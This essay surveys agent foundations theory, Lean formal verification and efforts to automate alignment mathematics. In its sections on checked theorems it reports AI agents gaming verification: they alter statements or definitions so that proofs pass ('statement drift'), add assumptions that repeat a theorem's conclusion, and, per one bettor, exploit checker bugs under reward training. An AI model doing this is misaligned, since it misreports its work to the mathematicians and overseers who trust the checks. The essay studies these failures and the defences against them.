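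5. It decides which of the remaining precursors are human, and pursues some combination of their goals.

An engineer who could have left the AI switched off is a precursor. So are the beings in the simulation story, who could have chosen not to run their simulation. Step 4 is meant to exclude the simulators. The AI would reject the simulation hypothesis because, under that hypothesis, the AI's makers were the wrong kind of creature.

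Step 2 needs a measure of intelligence. Given a loss function, one can draw policies at random and see what fraction do at least as well as the program. If only one in 1,024 does, the program scores 10 bits. A high score suggests that the program is an agent with roughly that goal. However, any program scores perfectly on a loss function that rewards whatever the program does. Armstrong and Mindermann argued from such cases that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, and Kosoy disagrees. Penalising complicated loss functions should help, because one that spells out a person's entire behaviour would be extremely long.

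The proposal assumes that people are close enough to agents with definite goals for step 2 to find those goals, and that the AI can recognise a human from a description of a running program. Somebody also has to choose how to combine the goals of people who disagree. The definition of a precursor also has a gap. If a hypothesis treats it as fixed that a certain engineer will build the AI, then under that hypothesis nothing she does could prevent the AI from existing, so she doesn't count as a precursor.

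No theorem shows that the protocol works, and some of the mathematics needed to prove one is missing. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves no regret bounds. It also leaves uncertainty about the loss function to future work, although an AI meant to learn somebody's values will start with that uncertainty. Attacks by simulators remain possible, but without the advantage of shorter bridge rules they should no longer look overwhelmingly likely. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It focuses on learning what programs output, because an agent can't in general learn about the physical world safely when some experiments are irreversible.

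### A logic that lacks a meaning

A physicalist agent should favour simple hypotheses, so it needs a way to measure simplicity. For infra-Bayesian hypotheses in general, one could write each in a formal language and give less weight to those with longer descriptions. Kosoy proposed such a language, and *Infra-Bayesian Logic* attempts to develop it. The grammar is reasonably well worked out, but the difficulty is in the *semantics*, the rule that assigns a mathematical object to each expression.

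A statement about a quantity represents an infra-Bayesian belief about it, which is a set. "And" takes the overlap of two such sets, and "or" takes their union along with all mixtures of its members. The operations of the logic must also be functions of an agreed kind that can be applied one after another. Spaces together with such functions form a *category*.

The natural candidate allows only continuous functions, which excludes "and" because it isn't continuous. For every positive integer n, "the quantity is exactly 1/n" contradicts "the quantity is exactly 0", so combining them with "and" leaves no possible value. But as n grows, the first statement approaches "the quantity is exactly 0", and combining that with the second leaves the value 0.

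Allowing discontinuous functions causes a different problem. The logic requires translating a statement about a function's output back into a statement about its input. Translating back through two functions in turn should give the same result as translating back through their composition. With discontinuous functions, each translation may have to add missing limit points to a set, so the two results can differ. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* reports the same defect for two intermediate classes of functions.

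Another attempt widened the beliefs themselves so that nearby statements always overlap a little, which made "and" continuous. But widening depends on distances, so this version admitted only functions that never increase the distance between two points. This excludes "and", which sometimes increases it. Allowing functions to double distances doesn't help, because applying two such functions in a row can quadruple them. Allowing any finite factor brings back the translation problem.

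A restricted version works for finite sets and statements about their members, but not for statements about other statements. It is enough for all the examples in the paper, but the restriction matters because even the set of possible beliefs about a single coin is infinite. It is unclear whether these failures are technical nuisances or signs of a deeper problem. Simplicity can also be measured by describing a hypothesis with a program that queries an unknown oracle, so the rest of the theory can be developed before the logic is settled.

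### Would Lean help at this stage?

Nobody can currently state "Physicalist Superimitation is safe" in Lean, and the full infra-Bayesian logic needs a semantics before anyone can prove anything about it.

The published properties of the bridge transform concern finite sets, and the objects involved are convex sets of finite lists of numbers. The result about the lamp would make a reasonable small formalization project. Formalizing the physicalist agents built on the transform would be riskier, because the definition of what an agent is responsible for may change and the monotonicity requirement already has a replacement.

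Unsettled definitions are arguably a reason to formalise early, since writing everything out exposes the bad ones. Infra-Bayesian logic offers some support for this. To set up the translation between statements in Lean, an author would have to prove the rule about doing two steps in turn, and would get stuck exactly where the attempts on paper failed. Kosoy told Filan that she similarly revises a model's assumptions when it leads to conclusions that make no sense, but she was describing mathematics in general. The failures in the logic were found through short counterexamples on paper. Lean would have made them harder to overlook, but would have required much more writing for each candidate.

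The problem with monotonicity comes from the theorem that the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. The theorem is true, so Lean's kernel would accept its proof, and a person would still have to notice that the agent can't prefer less suffering.

### Does the theory have to come first?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy justifies work on such remote questions by arguing that every basic question about agents bears on alignment, even when nobody can point to a specific danger. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand, it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained effect is likely to make the designers miss it.

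The argument has two weaknesses as a rule about the order of work. It assumes that an AI is worth building only if it can protect humanity by itself, which people who want AI systems for more modest jobs would dispute. It also doesn't show that every gap in understanding is large enough to matter. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a satisfactory theory of heat, though Kosoy would point out that a boiler explosion doesn't threaten all of humanity. She uses engines to make a milder claim, that someone who knows what heat and work are will reason better about a design even without calculations.

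Kosoy's own practice is less strict than the dilemma suggests. She proposed a particular approach to alignment while most of the theory behind it was missing, and that approach now shows which gaps matter most. Theory and approach also developed together in Abram Demski's work. While thinking about how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows, he ran into the question of what a shared truth could be for two agents with different points of view. He mentioned computationalism, the idea that what matters is which computations occur, as a possible answer. Kosoy told Filan that her theory makes this idea precise, because both agents can have beliefs about which programs are running and what they output. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would obey a version of Aumann's agreement theorem, since none of them would start from a prior built around its own point of view.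 This conjecture has not yet been proved, or even stated exactly.

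## Whether a checked theorem says what its author meant

Suppose somebody stated Kosoy's agreement conjecture in Lean and an AI system proved it. The result could still mislead if the formal statement wasn't the conjecture she had in mind, if it included assumptions she never made, or if a bug in the checker let it accept something false. Lean's official manual warns readers to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means (Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*). Software is much more helpful for checking the proof than for checking the meaning.

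### An off button that every agent obeys

In an invented example, an agent has an off button. Its policy takes one bit, which is true if someone is pressing the button, and returns another, which is true if the agent switches itself off.

```lean
def Obeys (policy : Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∃ pressed : Bool, pressed = true → policy pressed = true

theorem every_agent_obeys (policy : Bool → Bool) : Obeys policy :=
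  ⟨false, by simp⟩
```

The author wanted `Obeys` to mean that the agent switches off whenever someone presses the button. But the definition has ∃ ("there is") where it needs ∀ ("for every"), so it requires only one state of the button for which "if pressed, then off" is true. An "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the unpressed state always satisfies the definition. The theorem therefore holds for every possible agent, including one that always ignores the button, and Lean accepts it without a `sorry` or an unusual axiom.

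Changing ∃ to ∀ repairs the definition and makes the theorem false. Someone in a hurry might then rescue it with a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem trained_agent_obeys (policy : Bool → Bool)
    (trained : policy true = true) : Obeys policy := by
  intro pressed h
  rw [h]
  exact trained
```

The assumption named `trained` is that the agent switches off when someone presses the button, which is all the theorem was supposed to prove. The name misleadingly suggests a fact about the agent's history.

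These mistakes are easy to notice in a file this short but much harder to see in a long one, and AI agents make them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a theorem about quantum provers who try to fool a referee. Agents finished the Lean proof in 63 days and wrote all 126,367 lines of the final library. When a proof was difficult, they sometimes changed a statement or definition in a way that left the intended claim unproved, which Lu and colleagues call *statement drift*. For example, the original paper shows that a certain sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the sum as that expression, so there was nothing left to prove. Another lemma was meant to construct a measurement with certain properties, but the draft assumed that one existed.

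Counting `sorry`s gave a misleading picture of progress. On 29 April only the main theorem still had one, but 114 of the 283 definitions and results on the project's list weren't properly formalised. Restoring the intended statements then improved the work but raised the count from one to ten. The count reached zero on 23 May. By then the project also had automatic scanners, one of which looks for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion.

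Some of the differences that Lu and colleagues found between the published paper and the Lean code came from mistakes in the paper, whose main theorem needed two of its conditions tightened. For each difference, a person had to decide whether to correct the paper or the code.

It isn't clear how often models change the question when they formalize it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the formal statement and the proof together. Those models are now old, though, and a model has less reason to change a short logic problem than a theorem with a hundred-page proof.

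### Letting people write the statements

One simple remedy is for people to write the definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI help, and for AI systems to supply most of the proofs. A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, would do this for AI safety mathematics. Its candidates include work by Wentworth, Kosoy and the nonprofit LawZero, and older MIRI work such as logical induction.

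For each piece of mathematics, the proposer would first write a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with the definitions and statements but no proofs. A Lean file would closely match the article, with `sorry` in place of every nontrivial proof. The AI proofs would go in a separate file. A reader could then compare the article with the first Lean file and ignore the second.

The Lean file would also contain *sanity-check lemmas*, small facts that ought to be true if the definitions are right. One for the off button would be that an agent that never switches off does not obey:

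```lean
theorem defiant_agent_disobeys : ¬ Obeys (fun _ => false) := sorry
```

With ∀ in the definition, this lemma takes one line to prove. With ∃, nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof, because `every_agent_obeys` proves the opposite. Such lemmas catch only mistakes somebody thought to test for, but a definition that fails an obvious test is wrong.

The proposer, a trained mathematician, had seen the coding agent Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. He or she argues that there are robust tools for checking proofs but none for checking that a definition matches its intended meaning, so if AI systems write both the proofs and the definitions, people lose some of the protection they wanted from Lean. The proposer asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six. By July 2026 the proposal had no bids.

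The proposer says the approach works best when statements are short compared with their proofs. It would suit finite factored sets well, but logical induction would be harder because even its criterion involves running times. For the bounded FairBot results, Duclaux and colleagues restate their ten definitions in a single file for readers, and the compiler keeps the restatements consistent with the originals.

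### What Comparator guarantees

Separating statements from proofs helps only if the proofs actually prove those statements. Lean's *Comparator* checks that they do. The nonprofit that develops Lean built it for competitions where AI systems submit proofs.

Whoever wants the proof writes a *challenge* file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. They also list the axioms they will allow. The solver submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works roughly as follows.

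1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, so that any harmful code in the file can't affect the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the definitions and proofs as plain data.
3. It checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on is identical in the two files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, and through an independent kernel as well if the user asks for that.

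An agent that changed `Obeys` in its own file would fail at step 3. The manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" for proofs that might be dishonest, which it says include unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

A challenge file is easiest to trust when it depends on as little as possible. The one for *A trace costs one quantifier* (2026), a paper about quantum games, imports only Mathlib and spells out its remaining definitions, so readers don't have to trust the rest of the project. The independent check of the natural-latents theorem had the further advantage that a person wrote its statement before the proof appeared.

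But Comparator does not check whether the challenge file states what its author meant. If the challenge defines `Obeys` with ∃, then `every_agent_obeys` passes every step. Another problem arises when a challenge asks the solver to supply a definition. For example, it might ask for a proposition P and a proof that P is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the hope that P will be "true" or "false". The solver can choose the Riemann Hypothesis itself as P, which makes the proof immediate. According to Lean's documentation, such solutions always need another check, possibly by a person. This is awkward for agent foundations, where researchers are often looking for the definition itself.

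Two recent results in mainstream mathematics show how much depends on where the statement comes from. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. But Mathlib already contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in that definition. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release.

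OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, announced in September, also passed checkers that people in the Lean community had built. But in October mathematicians were still arguing about whether it answers the original question (Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*). Most theorems about agents are closer to this second case. Few of their definitions have been in a shared library where other people could use them and notice errors.

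### Axioms and hypotheses

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on at the moment someone runs it. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, presented at ICML in 2026, makes this check part of every build. It concerns the same result as Ondras's project on binding declarations. The Lean files store the expected list of axioms for each of their 56 declarations. Lean compares the actual lists with the stored ones, and the build fails if they differ, for example because a later contributor, human or AI, added an axiom to get past a hard step.

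*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project that verifies programs on the Ethereum blockchain, found that the command can leave some axioms off its list. The fault was in the command's report, not in the kernel. The project uses its own script instead, which traced the axioms behind all 102,116 definitions, theorems and other constants in its library and found only the usual three.

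A more serious limit is that the list of axioms doesn't include a theorem's hypotheses. The theorem `trained_agent_obeys` would pass any test of this kind, because `trained` is a hypothesis in its statement. The ICML project's requirement of a truthful oracle is also missing from the list. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own audit. Some of its theorems assume facts that link one part of the argument to another, and readers have to look for those in the statements.

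So somebody has to account for the hypotheses separately, as the Axiom Math group did for Aumann's theorem. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) makes this a rule for AI agents. Its audit ties each hypothesis to a quotation from the source, to a prerequisite that the source implies, or to something that Lean's way of encoding the mathematics requires. An agent that wanted to add `trained` would have to find a sentence in the source that assumes it. This seems to me — 

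the most useful of these habits for theorems about agents, whose informal versions tend to leave a lot unsaid.

### Who reads the statements?

All these methods still require people to do some reading. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library that formalises research papers in economics and computation and is organised to keep that reading short. A language model writes the Lean, the kernel checks the proofs, and a person is supposed to check that the formal statements match the paper's claims. Each paper has an interface file that contains only its definitions and theorem statements. For a paper on surge pricing in ride-hailing apps, the reviewer has 24 items to check instead of 142,131 lines of Lean.

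A web page shows each formal statement beside the paper's original, with buttons for recording whether they match. It also shows a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, written by an AI model that does not see the paper. Another model compares this translation with the paper. Garg warns that these models may overlook the same errors as the one that wrote the Lean, since they are all the same system.

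In June 2026 the library had 14 papers, three of them only partly formalised, with 293 statements to review. The AI judge had found that 290 matched. People had reviewed ten statements, all from one paper. Garg calls human review the main bottleneck.

Few authors can read Lean well enough to check that a theorem says what they meant. Garg prints the library's definition of Thompson sampling, which the work on reflective oracles also uses, and admits to being unable to tell whether it is right. Even a statement that looks right can depend on a bad definition elsewhere. For example, a theorem that some function is convex may not establish that it is convex if the library defines "convex" incorrectly.

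Lu and colleagues carried out the full review. They went through the main theorem with a coauthor of the original quantum paper and traced the theorem's definitions down to the basic notions of Lean. For a theory such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, there may be only a handful of people who know the theory well enough to do this, and they would also need to know Lean.

### Betting on the checker

The remaining worry is that Lean might accept a false proof, which has happened. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announces the fix and adds that the bug didn't affect people who used Comparator. Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It had no `sorry`, but it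 relied on another kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers as saying that they had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

Later in 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether someone would publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and experienced Lean users must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A subtly wrong statement would count, as would a bug in Lean.

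The bettor who expects this to happen argues from how companies train AI models. Lean checks every proof automatically, which makes it an attractive source of rewards, and training on rewards has repeatedly produced models that cheat. This training pushes a model to find whatever the checker gets wrong. As models improve, some of their tricks should get past a quick expert review too. The bettor has also learned from long experience in computer security not to call any system safe.

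The other bettor, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, agrees with much of this, including that more bugs will turn up and that some model will probably exploit one. But a trick that gets a false proof past the kernel tends to be brittle, and there are many other ways to inspect the same proof, most of which the trick won't have been designed to survive. The code for such tricks usually looks odd. And because Comparator exports the proof as plain data, experts can examine it without running anything dangerous.

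Independent checkers give more reason to trust that a proof is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker written in Lean itself, which made it possible to prove parts of the checker correct. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Mint reports that the communities used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

But adding more checkers doesn't catch a wrong statement. They would all accept `every_agent_obeys`, because its proof is valid for the theorem as stated. The sceptical bettor admits saying little about such errors, and both bettors think people should treat a new formal definition with as much suspicion as a new axiom. Wrong statements look like the larger risk for agent foundations, where definitions are new and few people read them.

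### When the model is wrong

A theorem can be faithful and correct and still not apply to the system people care about. The Ethereum project proves theorems about a mathematical model of Ethereum. Its developers can run test cases to check whether the model matches the real system, but they say "no theorem can establish" that match. Commercial software has the same problem. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything real people will do with it.

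The Ethereum developers can at least test their model against a running system, but nobody has equivalent test cases for a definition of an agent or for the assumption that one of two debaters is honest.

The off button shows how much a simple model can leave out. With ∀ in place of ∃, `Obeys` means what its author intended, and a proof that some policy satisfies it would be sound. But the policy receives the button's state as an input and cannot affect it, just as Alexei's game reaches him only through a screen. An agent like Emmy shares a room with the button and the people who might press it. She could lock the door and still satisfy the definition, as long as she would switch off if someone got in and pressed the button.

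## Whether AI systems can do the conceptual part of the research

Noticing that Emmy could lock the door takes a different skill from proving that she obeys the button. Somebody has to decide that the door belongs in the model before there is a theorem to give to a prover. By late 2026, AI systems had become extremely good at the mathematics that follows that decision.

### AI mathematics in late 2026

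Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude had written one in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

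The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It records which statements depend on which and describes each in plain language, so an agent can see what to prove next and what it can reuse. Claude also had a published simplification of Wiles's proof to follow, and Mathlib already contained the statement of the theorem. The agents did write definitions, but mostly of objects that number theorists had long agreed on.

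OpenAI has concentrated on new results. In May 2026 it released a disproof, found by one of its models, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten more open problems. OpenAI said at first that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

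On 6 October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so there was about one family for every eleven problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

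OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some because of faulty statements or hypotheses, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

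Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would be especially useful for judging what AI can do in a field like agent foundations, because the successes alone don't show what kind of problem the model can't solve.

Some later claims are harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in physics has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* also describes a study, led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof and the accompanying paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the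 problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

A public benchmark, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, gives a steadier measure of progress in writing Lean. It collects hard theorems, and Comparator checks every submitted solution. At the start of June 2026 the leading system, ByteDance's Seed Prover, had solved 45 problems. By late November Axiom Prover led with 264. The organisers add problems over time, so the two scores aren't quite comparable, but the improvement is large.

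### What carries over to agent foundations

The organisers of lean-eval ask for problems whose statements mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, plus perhaps a page of setup, and they prefer problems with a published solution on paper. A few results about agents nearly fit, such as the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets and the existence of a best policy for credal sets. After Fermat's Last Theorem, it is hard to believe that either is beyond current systems.

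A full treatment of logical induction or of Kosoy and Pathak's bandit algorithm would have to cover ordinary running time, which the Lean work on debate left out. The lean-eval leaderboard lists among Axiom Prover's solutions a theorem that some algorithm multiplies two n-digit numbers in time proportional to at most n log n. The Lean statement requires a formal machine and a bound on how many steps it takes. Proofs about running time are therefore possible in Lean, and an AI system can produce a difficult one.

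Another entry requires the solver to define the *Jacobian*, a geometric object attached to a curve, and the curve's *genus*, a number that gives the Jacobian's dimension. The file leaves both definitions blank and lists the properties they must have. If the curve has at least one point whose coordinates lie in the chosen number system, only one object has all these properties, apart from relabelling. So an AI system can find a definition when somebody has already written down conditions that determine it.

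Even those conditions leave a gap, because the most important one doesn't apply to curves that have no such point. A solver could declare that every one of these curves has genus zero and a Jacobian consisting of a single point, and the listed properties would still hold. Nothing suggests that Axiom Prover did this, and experts would recognise a wrong answer at once because the Jacobian is a standard object.

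Agent foundations seldom has conditions as good as these, as logical induction shows. Before 2016 a researcher could have listed properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have, such as probabilities that converge, become consistent in the limit and reflect patterns among theorems before the proofs arrive. An AI system asked for a definition could have answered that a good reasoner is one with all those properties, which would have met the request but explained nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues found a single condition, about traders who can't make unlimited money, that implies those properties and many others. It is easy to see afterwards why this is a better answer, but much harder to write a test for it in advance.

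AI systems may be starting to choose their own questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions answered in the October manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI systems are already doing part of the third task, finding conjectures, in established fields. New questions in those fields still rely on agreed definitions, such as that of a prime number.

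### What researchers found when they tried

In an early 2026 discussion on an AI safety forum, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell, who later produced the machine-checked proof about natural latents, wrote that Lorell was trying to hand tasks to language models about once a day. The models were most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts that bore on the problem. Sometimes they could complete a technical but conceptually simple proof by combining a few such facts. For anything new, the colleague wrote, they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

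Claude Code had, however, greatly sped up the pair's programming, though it had mediocre taste and needed close direction on research code. When another participant asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the colleague replied that it was too early to judge them, but that they were definitely better at what the old models could already do fairly well.

The natural-latents proof followed in August. In the same period, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, and Claude agents wrote most of the Lean proofs about bounded FairBots. These results are a large improvement on "almost always useless", but they don't contradict all of the earlier complaint, because in each case people had supplied the main definitions and knew what sort of result they wanted.

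Claude Opus 5's two-bit counterexample to the strict version of the natural-latents theorem was probably the closest thing to conceptual help. A good counterexample can change what people think a definition should be, and models can keep searching for counterexamples for far longer than people can. So far, the evidence for how often models help in this way is a handful of anecdotes from people who chose to report them.

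### Proofs as a filter

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in June 2026, under the name Sequent, to automate as much alignment research as it can. It values theory chiefly for quality control, because AI systems can generate far more research than anyone can read, and much of it will only look like progress. The founders argue that proofs give much stronger evidence than experiments about which ideas are worth pursuing. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an informal near-proof is worth hundreds. Filtering ideas this way lets a group run many more agents in parallel. Resolution also wants to alternate between theory and experiments, using each to catch mistakes the other misses.

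The founders don't claim that this removes the need for judgement. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say that current models lack the tacit knowledge of the best researchers. They plan to gather experienced people, have them make many decisions about which directions to follow, and collect data from which models could learn to make similar decisions. They compare the plan to giving a successful young professor a larger laboratory. They expect the work to resemble programming with an AI assistant, where people and machines gradually build something large, more than it resembles the runs in which a model tackled a set of Erdős problems unattended.

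The filter would catch some bad definitions, such as the failed versions of infra-Bayesian logic, where an AI system could have looked for the counterexamples. The monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism would pass, because the objection to it comes from outside the mathematics. Proofs can therefore rule out definitions that don't support the desired theorems, but someone still has to decide which theorems the definitions should support.

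Resolution's founders describe their theories as toy models and say that no formal proof will ever make further experiments pointless. They hope to prove that certain training methods become tolerably safe given enough time and data, under assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if no AI system tries to deceive them.

### Whether experiments could test a definition

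Alex Altair doubts that experiments are of much use in his field, agent foundations, which he describes as not quite mathematics and not quite science (Altair, 2025, *Agent foundations*). He wants to understand powerful agents as a real phenomenon, so he can't choose axioms without asking whether they describe anything real, as a pure mathematician may. He also can't start from observation as a scientist does, because such agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to create for an experiment. His methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he and others are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

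Altair's model is Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined computation well enough for people to prove important theorems about computers before anybody had built a modern one. Altair thinks Turing needed experience of computation to find the definition, and that Archimedes could not have found it. But once people have the right kind of experience, further data may not help. Altair believes researchers already have enough experience of agents and lack only an understanding of it.

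A critic attacked the comparison in a long reply, arguing that people remember the cases where elegant mathematics turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number where it didn't. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition, and nobody knows whether agency resembles it. The critic added that there are already agents to study, since people are intelligent and partly agentic, and anyone can run inexpensive experiments on current AI models. If a theory of agents doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about a future system.

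Another reader replied with a list of ideas that began in thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines, and noted that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them. The critic's answer seems right for relativity but less so for Turing's definition of computation, which won acceptance largely because several definitions turned out to be equivalent. A proof assistant can check that kind of equivalence.

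The disagreement affects how much of this work can be automated. If the critic is right, AI agents could propose definitions, derive what they imply about existing models and test the results, with little human help. If Altair is right, Resolution loses one of its two filters for this kind of work, and a model that produces a hundred definitions of an agent mainly gives people more to think through. Both could be partly right, since an experiment on current models might show that one definition is useless without ever showing that another is correct.

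Jeremy Gillen, who with Harwood found the flaw in the 2025 natural-latents proof, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he is joining Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. One of their reasons for going to Resolution is to try using AI to speed up their research, though Gillen says it isn't clear to him how much this will help. Their current projects are about what concepts are, what makes trust in another agent legitimate, and better foundations for game theory, and all three begin with unclear ideas that need definitions.

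### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

The general case for caution comes partly from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, two of the four people who wrote it, then helped to start Resolution. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether there is one in a picture. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, which according to Bowkis and colleagues include choosing which research directions to pursue.

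Their argument doesn't assume that an AI system is trying to sabotage anything.

1. Companies train AI systems on human approval. Where people's judgement is faulty, this rewards work that contains the mistakes people don't notice.
2. The systems also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers are not used to looking for. One example is naming a file "scheming_test" when the model under test can see the name.
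3. Many agents are copies of one model or learned from similar data, so they tend to be wrong together.
4. People combine all this work into an overall judgement that the next AI system is safe. If they treat related pieces of evidence as independent, they will be far too confident even when each piece is honest about its own uncertainty.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last step matters. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the only risk is that this theory is wrong, the chance is one in five.

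A mistake in a definition affects every theorem that uses it. If the definition of `Obeys` contained the wrong symbol, Lean could still check a thousand theorems about it, but those after the first would add no assurance about the off button.

Science usually recovers from bad judgement through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and then relativity made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because the test that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. The immediate danger is smaller in agent foundations, where a bad definition mostly wastes people's time until somebody uses it as a reason to trust a real system. But if Altair is right that experiments are of little use in this field, a bad definition may also go unnoticed for a long time.

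They propose training systems on easier tasks and learning to predict when the skill will transfer, or dividing hard judgements into parts that people can assess, as in debate. Neither method is ready, and debate has no good way yet to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. They also suggest giving agents the notes from research projects completed after the agents' training data ends, to see how well they continue the work. This test would suit agent foundations, because researchers could give a model everything that preceded a new definition and compare its proposals with the definition people eventually chose. However, there would be few cases to test, and a model might propose a different definition that was just as good.

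### Who is doing the work, and with what money

Resolution has far more money than this kind of theory usually attracts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Only part of the money will reach agent foundations, because Resolution's other areas include learning theory and debate. Some will also go to researchers elsewhere. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and to raise at least ten times their initial target if automation works.

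By comparison, the Manifund proposal to keep people in charge of the definitions asked for at most $30,000 and had no bids by July.

Other groups work on particular theories. Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL, works on the learning-theoretic agenda, and AIXI Labs is trying to develop Hutter's model into a theory of AI safety. The latter's open problem of how to normalise the universal distribution is largely a question of which definition to adopt, and a prover could help by working out what follows from each candidate.

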